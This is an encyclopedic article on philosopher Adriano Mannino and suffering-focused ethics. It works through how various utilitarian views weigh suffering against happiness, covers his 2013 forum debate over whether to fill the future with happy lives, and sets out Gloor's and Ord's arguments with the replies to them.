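# Adriano Mannino's advocacy of suffering-focused ethics in effective altruism

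## Who Adriano Mannino is, and what suffering-focused views say

Adriano Mannino is a philosopher and social entrepreneur who helped start the effective altruism movement in the German-speaking countries. In the early 2010s he argued that preventing intense suffering matters more than creating additional happy lives. This view is part of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Some of these views hold that other things matter too.

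### Career and roles

According to the Parmenides Foundation's profile *Adriano Mannino*, which lists publications up to 2023, Mannino studied philosophy and law at the universities of Bern and Zurich and earned his doctorate at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He co-founded and led three non-profit organisations, in human rights, animal rights and AI safety, as well as a data company. He then co-founded the Solon Center, which works on policy, and became a postdoctoral fellow at the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public at the University of California, Berkeley.

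The most important organisation here, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), began as GBS Switzerland, an association in Basel and the local chapter of a German humanist foundation. GBS Switzerland worked alongside a second association called Effective Altruism Switzerland. According to EAF's transparency page, GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to EAF in November 2015, and the second association dissolved a month later. So when Mannino set out his 2013 forum arguments about happy lives, the group around him was still GBS Switzerland. The same circle started the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a research group on reducing suffering, in 2013, according to EAF's list of projects. Mannino was FRI's executive director in 2015. FRI later changed its name to the Center on Long-Term Risk.

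Mannino co-founded the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and was its president until he resigned from the board. In an undated notice, EAF called him "the main creative mind behind many of our activities" and attributed his departure to strategic differences with the management, his wish to concentrate on research and writing, and possible conflicts of interest with new projects he meant to co-found. It did not explain the strategic differences. Nothing in the notice suggests a disagreement over ethics, and the board wrote that both sides still shared the goal of reducing the suffering of all sentient beings.

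He probably left in late 2016. The Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF's) *Annual Review 2017* places a "change in executive management" at the end of that year, and its *Our plans for 2017* mentions a recent leadership change. Neither document names him, and a board president need not be an executive manager, so this is an inference. The date fits the notice, which credits him with four years of building the movement, since EAF dates its community work in the region from 2012. If he did leave then, he led the organisation under the EAF name for only about a year, and most of his work there belongs to its predecessors. EAF has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024.

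His publications since then range well beyond suffering and include a 2021 book on triage and distributive justice, a book on the Covid-19 crisis with the philosopher Nikil Mukerji, and German editions, with commentary, of essays by Peter Singer and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In 2025 TEDx Saarbrigge announced him as an incoming fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights. Harvard Kennedy School's *Adriano Mannino* describes a project there on digital threats to democracy.

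Suffering became prominent in his public work again in May 2026 with a podcast, "Suffering and Social Change", which he hosts with the writer and journalist Nils Althaus. Audible's *Suffering and Social Change* (2026) describes the podcast as conversations about the nature, causes and consequences of severe suffering, and about how to stop the worst from happening. The only item on that page, dated 15 May 2026, lasts a minute, which is too short to set out a moral theory. The description doesn't indicate how much weight Mannino now gives suffering against happiness.

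### Four ways of weighing suffering against happiness

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Lucius Caviola, another co-founder of EAF, frames its central question as what we should do with limited resources if our aim is to do the most good. This question doesn't specify what counts as good. Two people can accept the same evidence about what a donation achieves and still give to different charities, because one thinks relieving misery counts for more than adding joy.

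A choice between two worlds shows how much these views can differ. One world is empty. The other contains one person whose life is torture and N people whose lives are happy. S is the amount of suffering in the life of torture and h is the amount of happiness in each happy life, both positive numbers on a common scale. The empty world has a value of zero, and the question is how large N must be before the populated world is better.

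Symmetric utilitarianism, which many writers call classical utilitarianism, gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering and holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. For the populated world that total is Nh − S, so a symmetric utilitarian prefers that world when N > S/h. If the suffering from the torture (S) is a thousand times the happiness in one good life (h), 1,001 happy people are enough to outweigh it.

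On a negative-leaning utilitarian view, happiness still counts, but a unit of suffering weighs k times as much as a unit of happiness, where k is greater than 1. The weight k is the exchange rate, or how many units of happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. The sum is now Nh − kS, and the condition becomes N > kS/h. With k = 10, the populated world must contain just over 10,000 happy lives. With k at one million, it must contain just over a billion, which is still fewer than are alive today. However large k is, a large enough finite N satisfies the condition.

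Someone who holds a threshold view denies this, because she thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond some intensity. If torture is beyond that threshold, no N makes the populated world better. Below the threshold, she can still add and subtract happiness and suffering, so the condition is again N > S/h (or N > kS/h, if she also weights milder suffering). The threshold depends on how intense the suffering is, not on its total. A million mild headaches may add up to as much suffering as one life of torture, even though none of them comes near the threshold. She also doesn't have to treat torture as infinitely bad. She could reach the same verdict by holding, for example, that extra happy lives add less and less value, so that their total value approaches a ceiling, and that torture is worse than that ceiling is good.

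Negative utilitarianism, the simplest of the four to state, holds that an act is right if it leads to the least suffering, and that happiness has no value in itself. The populated world is worth −S, whatever N is, so the negative utilitarian always prefers the empty one.

The threshold view and negative utilitarianism therefore give the same answer about torture, but they differ on milder suffering. In a general introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding discuss an objection by the philosopher Thomas Hurka that a negative utilitarian must prefer nothing at all to a world of billions of ecstatically happy people in which one person has a brief toothache. Hurka finds this absurd. His objection does not count against a threshold view on which a toothache falls far below the threshold. The table gives the smallest N that makes the populated world better, first when the only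 suffering is the life of torture and then when it is a toothache, with the toothache set at a thousandth of the happiness in one good life.

| View | Condition on N, with torture | Smallest N if S = 1,000h | Smallest N with only a toothache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric utilitarianism | N > S/h | 1,001 | 1 |
| Negative-leaning utilitarianism, k = 10 | N > kS/h | 10,001 | 1 |
| Threshold view, with torture above the threshold | none suffices | none | 1 |
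| Negative utilitarianism | none suffices | none | none |

Suppose the populated world is copied M times, so that it holds M lives of torture and MN happy ones. The weighted sum is M(Nh − kS), which has the same sign as before. On the first two views, only the ratio of happy to tortured lives matters, so a vast future makes the total larger in magnitude without changing whether it is positive or negative. On the other two views, the number of tortured lives is decisive, so a bigger future of the same composition is worse.

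The weight k has a meaning of its own only if we can measure S and h without first asking how much each of them matters. Suppose one person thinks the torture is a million times as large as the happiness in a good life and sets k at 1, while another thinks it is a thousand times as large and sets k at 1,000. The first calls their view symmetric and the second calls theirs negative-leaning, but they would always agree about this choice, because both require just over a million happy lives. To tell the two views apart, we need an independent measure, such as felt intensity multiplied by duration, and it is far from clear how to compare the intensity of an agony with that of a joy.

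The example also concerns which world to create, starting from nothing, so someone who prefers the empty world need not want to empty a populated one. Knutsson and Vinding stress that a ranking of outcomes is different from a theory of right action, and that someone can deny that anything is good in itself and still hold that it is wrong to destroy.

### Views outside the utilitarian family

All four views above rank outcomes by welfare, but much of suffering-focused ethics does not. Some of the views that Knutsson and Vinding describe are pluralist, combining a central duty to reduce suffering with other duties, or with rights that protect people's lives and autonomy. Others start from character and from virtues such as compassion. Still others prioritise reducing suffering only in politics and leave people freer in private life. Suffering-focused views are also old and not only Western.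 The eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Shantideva taught that we should dispel everyone's pain.

One of their examples is the Principle of Unacceptable Tradeoffs, which Ohlsson proposed in 1979. It forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when this would cause someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. In the torture case, the principle would seem to rule out creating the populated world at any N, just as a threshold view does. But it would do so by prohibiting a kind of tradeoff, which requires no figure for S or h.

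People can also arrive at a focus on suffering indirectly, by starting from the belief that adding beings to the world never makes it better. That belief isn't itself about suffering, but for someone who also holds the ordinary belief that a miserable life is bad, most of what remains to be done is to prevent misery. Knutsson and Vinding find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake, so that a life can be flawed or flawless but never better than flawless. They call this controversial and say that their position does not depend on it.

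They also point out that views can be suffering-focused to different degrees. A utilitarian with k = 1.01 is negative-leaning by definition, but would act like a symmetric utilitarian nearly all the time.

The language of Mannino's organisations is too loose to show which of these views he holds. Any of the four utilitarians could accept the goal of reducing the suffering of all sentient beings, since even the symmetric one counts less suffering as an improvement if nothing else changes. EAF's charter commits it to improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible, without giving suffering special priority. The *Annual Review 2017* is more pointed, with its vision of "a world without extreme suffering", but it dates from after the change of management and adds that the world should offer a fulfilling life to all sentient beings. The labels are even harder to apply to Mannino's later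 writing, where he objects to aggregation, the adding up of benefits and harms across individuals, on which the utilitarian sums above depend.

### The moral claim and the empirical claim

The moral claim that suffering counts for more than happiness neither implies nor follows from the empirical claim that there is more suffering than happiness in the world. People often confuse the two, partly because those who hold the first are widely assumed to believe the second.

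Let H be the total happiness in a world and S its total suffering. On a weighted view, the world is better than nothing when H/S > k, where k is the weight given to suffering relative to happiness. Choosing k is a moral judgment, while H/S is an empirical matter. Suppose everyone agrees that there is five times as much happiness as suffering. A symmetric utilitarian (k = 1) calls this world good on balance, and so does a negative-leaning one with k = 3. One with k = 10 calls it bad, despite agreeing on the facts. If there were instead twice as much suffering as happiness, the symmetric utilitarian would also call the world bad on balance, without giving suffering any extra weight.

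The empirical question matters most for wild animals. EAF justified its research on them by their "staggering numbers", and a symmetric utilitarian who believes that most of them live short and painful lives has as much reason to care about the subject as anyone.

A second empirical question, the relative cost of preventing suffering and creating happiness, often matters more for what people do. Suppose a charity can spend the same sum either to prevent 10 units of suffering or to create 4 units of happiness. The symmetric utilitarian chooses prevention, because 10 is more than 4. If the money could instead prevent 4 units of suffering or create 10 of happiness, she would choose happiness, while anyone with k above 2.5 would still choose prevention. A donor who gives only to relieve suffering may therefore hold any of the views in the table, and one would have to ask what she would do if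 happiness became cheap to create.

The ratio of happiness to suffering doesn't matter to a negative utilitarian, or to someone who holds the threshold view when extreme suffering is at stake. Either could believe that nearly every life is wonderful and keep the same priorities. Her priorities depend on how much of the suffering that concerns her is still to come and how much of it anyone can prevent.

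## Must we fill the future with happy lives? Mannino's 2013 argument

Mannino made his 2013 argument in the comments under a post by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit working on AI safety. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2013), published *Four focus areas of effective altruism* on 8 July 2013 to describe the young movement for newcomers. He divided it into work on poverty, animal suffering, the far future and the movement itself. He wrote that many effective altruists value future people roughly as much as people now alive, "and therefore think that nearly all potential value" lies in the well-being of the astronomical numbers who could one day exist. He cited a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the 2013 dissertation of another philosopher, Nick Beckstead. People who held this view worked on existential risks, which threaten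 to end humanity or ruin its long-term prospects.

Mannino objected to the word "therefore" because it suggested to him that anyone who rejects the conclusion must care less about people because they live later. He agreed that such a time preference is irrational. But he wrote that one can care equally about everyone, whenever and wherever they live, and still not want to fill the universe with happy people. He thought there was something true and important in the slogan "Make people happy, not happy people", but admitted that it was hard to say what. The discussion took place on the forum LessWrong, which lists his side of it under *All of Adriano_Mannino's Comments + Replies*.

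### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument that Muehlhauser compressed into one sentence needs four premises:

1. A person's well-being counts equally whenever she lives.
2. It is good, and morally important, to bring about happy lives that would not otherwise exist.
3. If humanity survives, there could be astronomically more people in the future than there are today.
4. Those future lives would contain enough happiness to outweigh their suffering.

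Together these imply that most of what is at stake is in the far future and that humanity's survival matters enormously. Mannino objected that Muehlhauser's sentence based this conclusion on equal weight for future people, when the conclusion depends mostly on the claim about creating happy lives.

Suppose a donor can cure a hundred people of a painful disease now, or cure a hundred people who will exist in 2500 whatever she does and will have the same disease. If cost and certainty are the same and she gives present and future people's well-being equal weight, she should be indifferent. Now suppose she could instead cause a hundred additional happy people to be born in 2500. Equal weight doesn't settle whether she should, because if she declines, there is nobody in 2500 whose well-being she has neglected.

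Muehlhauser deleted "therefore" and kept the rest of the sentence. (The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum still has the word.) Mannino replied that the sentence still implied the inference, since it opened with the equal value of future people. He proposed saying that many effective altruists think it morally urgent to bring new people with good lives into existence. Muehlhauser disliked that wording because it seemed to assume presentism, the view that only the present is real. Mannino rejected presentism too, and said he meant causing the existence of people who would not otherwise have existed. That comparison between two possible histories makes sense whether or not the future is already real.

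Mannino then explained that he kept insisting because someone who accepts the claim about creating happy people will almost certainly end up near Bostrom and Beckstead's position, even if she values present people more, while someone who accepts only equal weight might end up with any position. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the future could hold 10^16 people, a figure chosen only for illustration. If each counts for a tenth as much as a person alive today, together they count for as much as 10^15 present people, and in 2013 there were about seven billion. But a discount that compounds at 1% a year divides the value of well-being 10,000 years from now by more than 10^43. Mannino accordingly granted that the argument has to exclude a "very heavy" preference for the present.

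But the same arithmetic causes trouble for Mannino's own wording. He usually described the missing premise as a claim about moral urgency. When Beckstead said that most people would think a future with great human influence is a good thing, Mannino answered that it might be good without being urgent. But the argument doesn't depend on urgency. If creating a happy life has just a thousandth of the value of an equal benefit to someone alive, 10^16 such lives are worth 10^13 of those benefits. To block the conclusion, he has to deny either that the value of extra happy lives adds up in this way or that we must bring about whatever is best, and a utilitarian cannot easily deny the second.

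Symmetric utilitarians usually get the creation premise from the total view, which ranks populations by their total well-being. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, draws the same conclusion as Muehlhauser, that on this view and many others, reducing existential risk becomes one of the main moral issues facing humanity. The chapter also explains that, on the total view, any world, however good, is worse than one with enough people whose lives are all barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

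Rejecting the premise also raises a difficulty. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to conceive a child who is certain to be wretched, because the child's life would be so bad. Why, then, isn't the goodness of a happy child's life a reason to conceive that child? Mannino had thought Beckstead's dissertation was heading towards this parallel between the "wretched child" and the "happy child", and Beckstead confirmed that he argued for some of it in his fourth chapter. Mannino said that non-existence creates no problem while a miserable existence does. This states the asymmetry clearly, but someone who finds the parallel convincing will want to know what explains it.

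Muehlhauser declined to expand the passage, saying that his readers were new to the movement and that time-discounting was common among people with a background in economics. Mannino was thinking of readers inside the movement, where hardly anyone defended a preference for the present. He complained that when he disagreed with Bostrom and Beckstead, people immediately assumed he valued present people more than future ones.

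### Agreement about the far future, disagreement about survival

Beckstead replied that negative utilitarians might accept the sentence. They care about suffering, and nearly all possible suffering, like nearly all possible happiness, lies in the huge populations of the far future. If "value" includes negative value, they too should think that most of it lies there. Mannino agreed, calling Beckstead's general conclusion "very obvious". He said the difficulty was finding out how to improve the far future.

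That agreement does not settle the dispute over existential risk. Suppose again that a surviving humanity would produce 10^16 future lives, with 1% of them miserable and the rest happy. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 100 trillion lives in expectation, of which 99 trillion are happy and one trillion miserable. To a symmetric utilitarian this looks excellent, unless the miserable lives are extraordinarily bad. For someone who gives no weight to creating happy lives, nothing offsets the trillion miserable ones, although she may still want to prevent extinction to save the people alive now. Both would welcome a project that halved the share of miserable lives. Mannino made the general point that people can agree that future lives count equally and that the far future dominates, and still disagree about reducing extinction risk or colonising space.

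Mannino's remarks about colonisation drew a different objection. He had written that our future existence would "inevitably" produce miserable lives, probably in astronomical numbers if the population grew astronomically. The objector asked why this was inevitable when a superintelligent singleton could guarantee a minimum standard of living for everyone ever born or created. A singleton is a single agent that controls the whole future, in this case an AI with benevolent goals. The objector was almost certainly Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, who later thanked Mannino for the explanation and said that the word "inevitable" had confused him.

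Mannino conceded that a singleton could do this, but answered that nothing guarantees one will arise or be friendly. His claim was about the expected number of miserable lives, meaning the average of the possible numbers, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the guarantee holds, and that otherwise one life in a thousand is miserable. With 10^16 lives, the expected number of miserable ones is still 100 billion, roughly as many as all the humans who have ever lived. So giving up "inevitably" does little to weaken his argument. But the same calculation gives a far larger expected number of happy lives, so it settles the question only for people who think happy lives cannot compensate for miserable ones.

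Mannino did not answer the objector's further point that space colonisation could produce an astronomical number of good years of life without population growth, if people who already exist went on living after the solar system's usable energy had run out. This bears directly on the two-premise analysis, because someone who cares about making existing people happy, but not about creating new happy people, could still value colonisation greatly. How much they valued it would depend on whether such long lives are possible and whether the extra years keep their value.

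The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, asked in the same thread whether negative and classical utilitarians could agree on a policy for the cosmos. Negative utilitarians are indifferent between very different futures as long as nobody creates experience below "hedonic zero", the point where a mind feels neither good nor bad. Classical utilitarians could then create their vast, happy populations. Pearce wondered whether this was too optimistic. His proposal again relies on a guaranteed minimum, so it needs the same assurance that Mannino thought nobody could give.

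### No number of happy lives?

On the question of how many happy people it takes to make up for one miserable existence, Mannino wrote that he took "the zero option" very seriously, by which he evidently meant that happy lives make up for none of the misery. He said it would have been no problem whatsoever if he had never been born, but it clearly would have been a problem if he had been born into misery.

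This gives the same answer as negative utilitarianism when the choice is between an empty world and one with N happy lives and one life of torture. But Mannino's remark is only about happiness in lives that need not have existed. Unlike a negative utilitarian, he can hold that the happiness of people who exist anyway matters a great deal, and his slogan suggests that he did. The zero option also doesn't follow from the claim that non-existence is harmless. One could agree that nobody is worse off for never having been born and still think that a world with happy people in it is better, and that their happiness can make up for some misery.

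Brian Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering, expresses a similar view in *Omelas and Space Colonization* (2013), which Mannino cited by title. He starts from Ursula K. Le Guin's story of a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. He argues that even readers who would accept that bargain should hesitate about colonising space, because the expected ratio of suffering to happiness there is far higher than in the story. In an appendix, he writes that nonexistence is "completely fine for everyone" and that creating joyful individuals has no moral urgency. Tomasik thanks Mannino for inspiring a section, without saying which, so Mannino may have influenced some of these arguments.

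*The Weight of Suffering* (2022), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, later reached a related conclusion without any premise about non-existence. It argues that a few plausible principles imply that some depth of suffering cannot be compensated by any amount of well-being. One key premise is that adding any number of happy lives to a population is bad overall if enough lives not worth living are added with them, even if those lives are only slightly bad. The other denies that a large enough number of slightly bad lives is always worse than a population of terrible ones. Roughly, this means that some group of terrible lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Replacing the slightly bad lives with that group makes the addition worse still, however many happy lives it includes, so no number of happy lives can compensate for the terrible ones.

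### What ordinary exchange rates imply

Mannino also had an argument for readers who reject the zero option. Even if non-existence is a moral problem, he wrote, the expected value of the future is negative if dystopias are likely enough, or if it takes sufficiently many happy lives to make up for one miserable life. He linked to Tomasik's page of dystopian scenarios and warned against optimism bias.

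Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, replied that even Tomasik expected future happiness to exceed future suffering by a factor of 2 to 50, if one trades pain against pleasure at ordinary rates. Tomasik joined the discussion and accepted the range, but he called the ordinary rates "insane", describing them as something like accepting one minute of medieval torture for a few days or weeks of good life. At his own rate, he said, the future was almost guaranteed to be negative in expectation. He still gave about a 30% chance that it would be better for life from Earth to colonise space, because that life might prevent suffering elsewhere.

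The table starts with happiness and suffering measured at ordinary rates, then multiplies suffering by an extra weight k. Each entry is the value of the future per unit of suffering, which equals the ratio of happiness to suffering minus k. The weights of 1, 10 and 100 are illustrative; nobody in the thread proposed them.

| Extra weight on suffering (k) | Happiness twice suffering | Happiness 50 times suffering |
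|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 (good) | +49 (good) |
| 10 | −8 (bad) | +40 (good) |
| 100 | −98 (bad) | −50 (bad) |

Anyone with a weight below 2 should call the future good across Tomasik's whole range, and anyone with a weight above 50 should call it bad. In between, the verdict depends on the facts. Suppose the ordinary rate is one week of good life for a minute of torture. Someone with a weight of 10 would require ten weeks, and someone with a weight of 100 would require nearly two years. At the optimistic end of the range, a person would have to require almost a year of good life for each minute of torture to judge the future bad. Many people might require that much, but this is a far weaker position than holding that no amount would be enough.

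Giving all suffering the same weight is a simplification. In *All of Brian_Tomasik's Comments + Replies*, Brian Tomasik says he doesn't care much about mild suffering and cares about "mostly just torture-level suffering". If a tenth of future suffering is that severe and gets a weight of 100, while the rest gets a weight of 1, the average weight is 10.9 and a future at the 50-to-1 end is good again.

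The factor of 2 to 50 is also a ratio of expected amounts, so it is compatible with a serious risk of a terrible future. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and a 20% chance of 10 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. Expected happiness is 82 and expected suffering is 28, a ratio of about 2.9, despite the 20% chance of a terrible future.

Someone in the thread remarked that by "insane" Tomasik meant only that the rate was very different from his own, and that Tomasik admitted having no reason to favour his own rate over other people's. Mannino thought there was a reason. He suspected that people's rates are closer to Tomasik's in cases they clearly recognise as altruistic, and closer to Shulman's only in cases they think of, confusedly in his view, as egoistic. Without that confusion, people should end up agreeing with Tomasik. Mannino didn't say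 what the confusion was, but elsewhere in the thread he asked whether the "others" we should help are persons or "person-moments". He may have meant that my later self is in effect someone else, so accepting pain now for pleasure later is already a trade between two individuals. The argument would then depend on this controversial view of personal identity.

Shulman asked which cases he had in mind, and offered four that suggest the opposite. People don't favour euthanasia for a pet with a painful but treatable injury and a long healthy life ahead. They aren't eager to campaign for preventing births in order to prevent the pain of childbirth. They don't consider one instance of torture worse than many deaths that deprive people of happy lives. And they favour having children whose lives will contain some pain.

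Mannino never answered, and neither man offered survey data. Shulman's cases count against giving suffering very high weight in general, but some are weaker evidence than others against Mannino's argument. The pet and the people whose deaths are weighed against torture already exist, so a defender of his view can say that each has an interest in continuing to live. The pain of childbirth falls mostly on women who want the child. The torture case does count against a threshold view, since people seem willing to let enough lost happiness outweigh even extreme suffering, though death also frustrates plans and leaves others to grieve.

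Having children is the most familiar way of creating new lives. Most people think it permissible and don't blame those who remain childless, which fits Mannino's claim that creating happy people is not urgent. But every child has some small chance of a miserable life. If happy lives cannot make up for any of that misery, then a child's own prospects, however good, give prospective parents only a reason against having the child, and few people think about parenthood that way.

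## Can happiness outweigh extreme suffering? Objections and replies

*The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* is the fullest statement of the case from Mannino's circle. FRI published it in August 2016, three years after his forum comments, and FRI's successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, still hosts it. Mannino had been FRI's executive director the year before, but he doesn't seem to have written it. The current page has no byline, and the bibliographic entry for Gloor (2016) lists Lukas Gloor as sole author. Gloor had written a 2015 policy paper on AI with Mannino and others, so the article is good evidence of his colleagues' views but weaker evidence of Mannino's own.

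### Four intuitions

Gloor describes four intuitions, any of which could lead someone to give suffering priority. He doesn't build a theory himself, but he asks that a finished theory respect that priority.

Gloor begins with the slogan Mannino had defended, "making people happy, not happy people", which goes back to the philosopher Jan Narveson. He imagines someone who has time to visit only one of two planets. They could create a million happy beings on an empty planet, or give a thousand miserable beings on the other the means to live happily. Many people would help the miserable thousand. They might choose this only because those beings already exist, so Gloor adds another comparison. Most people would rather let a thousand happy beings become miserable than keep them happy by creating a million new miserable ones. Possible beings therefore seem to count fully when they would be miserable,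 but much less when they would be happy.

Gloor offers a choice between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years (about 2,000 weeks) of bliss in a perfect virtual reality. Anyone who chooses death apparently thinks that happiness cannot make up for such suffering, at least in her own case. Gloor admits that some people would choose the torture and bliss, but doubts that this entitles them to apply the same exchange rate to others. Someone who crosses hot sand to swim in the sea may find the pain worth it. It is much less obvious that you should run a computer that uses 10% of its capacity to create isolated moments of hot-sand pain and 90% to create isolated moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation to connect them. But this may just show that happiness must go to the person who suffered if it is to compensate her, which would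 be as true of the pain from hot sand as of torture.

His third intuition is that happiness consists in the absence of suffering, as many Buddhists and Epicureans hold. In his thought experiment, a thousand monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all. You can't save them, but you can release a gas that would make their last minutes euphoric. Gloor expects readers to feel roughly indifferent about releasing it, whereas nobody would be indifferent to turning the mild pain of a thousand people into agony. On this view, we seek pleasure mainly because it relieves cravings, and someone without cravings lacks nothing.

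The last intuition is that happiness has diminishing returns. In one thought experiment, ten billion people live perfectly happy lives. You could multiply their number by a billion, but then everyone's life, though still worth living, would contain a lot of mild suffering and some moments of strong suffering. Most people would probably keep the smaller population, although many would welcome doubling it if the quality stayed perfect. Gloor infers that extra happiness matters less and less as the total grows, while each extra miserable life remains equally bad. But if the value of happiness levels off and that of suffering doesn't, adding nearly perfect lives to a huge happy world makes it worse, because their joys add almost nothing and their small pains count in full. Gloor sees this as a problem and suggests that minor pains within happy lives don't add up in this way.

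Someone persuaded by the intuition about the monks ends up close to negative utilitarianism, while someone persuaded only by the one about the planets can still think that happiness outweighs a great deal of suffering among people who exist anyway.

### Ord's essay and the end of the world

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, had already argued against views of this kind. In February 2013, surprised that friends in the movement called themselves negative utilitarians, he tried to talk them out of the view. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord uses the name for a family of views and raises a separate objection to each.

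| Version | What it holds | Objection to this version |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | A utopia could lose nearly all its joy and be no worse |
| Lexical | Happiness counts, but no amount outweighs any suffering | Avoiding one pinprick would justify giving up the utopia |
| Lexical threshold (the threshold view) | No amount of happiness outweighs suffering beyond some point | Somewhere a tiny difference must be decisive |
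| Weak (the negative-leaning view) | Suffering counts more, at some exchange rate | No common scale gives "more" a meaning |

Ord also argues that all four can favour outcomes that are worse for everyone. He does not object to classical utilitarians who focus on suffering because relieving it usually does more good than adding happiness.

Ord claimed that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) objected that Ord made strong claims without caveats, and listed academics who had defended the view or a similar one, including Mannino's co-author Thomas Metzinger. Magnus Vinding answered Ord in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, conceded much more.

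The oldest objection comes from R. N. Smart, who named negative utilitarianism in 1958. He pointed out that its adherents would have to support destroying the world, since this would cause far less suffering than it prevented. The objection applies most directly to the absolute and lexical versions, because neither allows happiness to outweigh the suffering that destruction would prevent. Ord adds that anyone who thinks the average human life contains more bad than good must regard a mother's early death, other things being equal, as wonderful news.

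Vinding replies that other things are almost never equal, and that classical utilitarians have the same problem. They must approve of killing someone's mother if isolated simulated lives of pure bliss replace her, and even of torturing her first if the bliss is great enough. Contestabile agrees that the danger lies in consequentialism generally, and proposes human rights as a limit on what anyone may do to improve the world.

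These replies answer the charge that negative utilitarians, and only they, would have to become killers, but they don't change how negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes. Someone who adds a right to life to the theory can hold that she must not destroy the world. She would still have to call it an improvement if a natural catastrophe painlessly ended the world, even in Hurka's case of the single toothache.

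The threshold view has a milder form of the problem, which Andreas Mogensen examines in *The weight of suffering*. If one sufficiently terrible life makes any future worse than none, and such a life is virtually certain to occur, it would be better if nobody were ever born again. Mogensen mentions that one could avoid this conclusion by setting the threshold so low that perhaps no future life will fall below it, or by holding that we have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which population is best. Requiring many terrible lives to make the future bad doesn't help much, because the future population could be very large. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people. Even if it took ten billion terrible lives, each person's chance of living one would have to be below one in 10^18 to keep the expected number under ten billion.

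To test whether happiness matters at all, Ord imagines a utopia whose people live in love and joy without suffering, then face losing nearly everything except the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. On the absolute version of negative utilitarianism, this loss doesn't matter. On the lexical version, we should bring it about if that spares one inhabitant a prick from a rose thorn. Vinding thinks much of the example's force comes from words such as "threat" and "loss", because in real life people who lose their happiness suffer. He would instead ask which world to create from nothing, the joyful one or one whose inhabitants are perfectly untroubled. He doesn't find it clear that choosing the untroubled world would be wrong.

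The correction is fair, but it also weakens the example of the monks, who start out contented. Gloor concedes in a footnote that if they were already euphoric, sending them back to meditation might seem bad. If neither case has a starting point, the question is whether bliss is better than contentment. Many people will think it is, and for them Ord's objection to the absolute version stands. The pinprick case is a harder problem for the lexical version, which implies that universal contentment is better than universal bliss if the bliss comes with a single prick from a thorn.

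### A heavier weight, and trades that everyone wants

A negative-leaning utilitarian avoids all this by counting happiness for less than suffering, but she needs an independent scale to give the extra weight on suffering meaning. Ord can think of only two candidates. Using moral importance as the scale turns the view back into classical utilitarianism. If the scale is contribution to a person's well-being, the extra weight makes some trades morally bad even though they are good for the person who makes them.

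Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 of happiness, both measured by their contribution to well-being, so that each person gains 5. A negative-leaning utilitarian who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness has to call the trade bad, because its moral value per person is 10 − 50 = −40. Ord considers this the main argument against every version of negative utilitarianism. His everyday example is a hungry person who would rather see the end of a film than leave to eat.

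Vinding proposes felt intensity as the scale, and says that a pain of a given intensity could harm a person more than an equally intense pleasure benefits her. The extra weight would then be part of her well-being, so no trade could be good for her but morally bad. Vinding admits that such a scale is questionable. But without one, "suffering matters equally" is as unclear as "suffering matters more", so Ord's objection gives no reason to prefer symmetry.

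The film-goer remains a difficulty, because if extra weight on hunger makes staying bad for her, she is mistaken about her own good. Vinding accepts that people often make such mistakes, and notes that many apparent trades of pain for pleasure, such as going to the gym, also prevent later discomfort. He adds that people may refuse intense suffering even when a classical utilitarian calculates that the pleasure on offer is large enough, and in that case the classical utilitarian overrides their judgment. Ord's argument therefore favours respecting people's own exchange rates between pain and pleasure, whatever they are. Something like a threshold would then apply only to people who would refuse Gloor's week of torture.

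Contestabile draws this conclusion and gives up every version of negative utilitarianism that overrides trade-offs within a life. He keeps what he calls moderate negative utilitarianism, which lets each person weigh happiness against suffering in her own life and gives extra weight only to lives that are bad overall. On this view, a trade-off that makes every life better by the standards of the person living it can never make the total worse. He says that in practice this amounts to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

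This view completely answers the worse-for-everyone argument, but it gives priority to wretched lives, whereas Gloor was concerned with wretched experiences. Someone who is tortured for a week and then has forty good years may well judge her life good overall, and the view then gives her torture no special weight.

### Where a threshold could begin

Ord objects to the threshold view by imagining a long series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is only finitely many times as bad as the one below it, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. A happy year can presumably outweigh a pinprick, so enough happiness can outweigh agony. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must find a point where a barely detectable increase in pain, or one more pinprick, makes things infinitely worse, or some small amount of value that no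 additional happiness could provide.

Vinding objects that Ord needs to prove, but only assumes, that values can be added and multiplied like ordinary numbers. A defender of the threshold can say that agony is worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it "infinitely" worse or believing in a sharp boundary.

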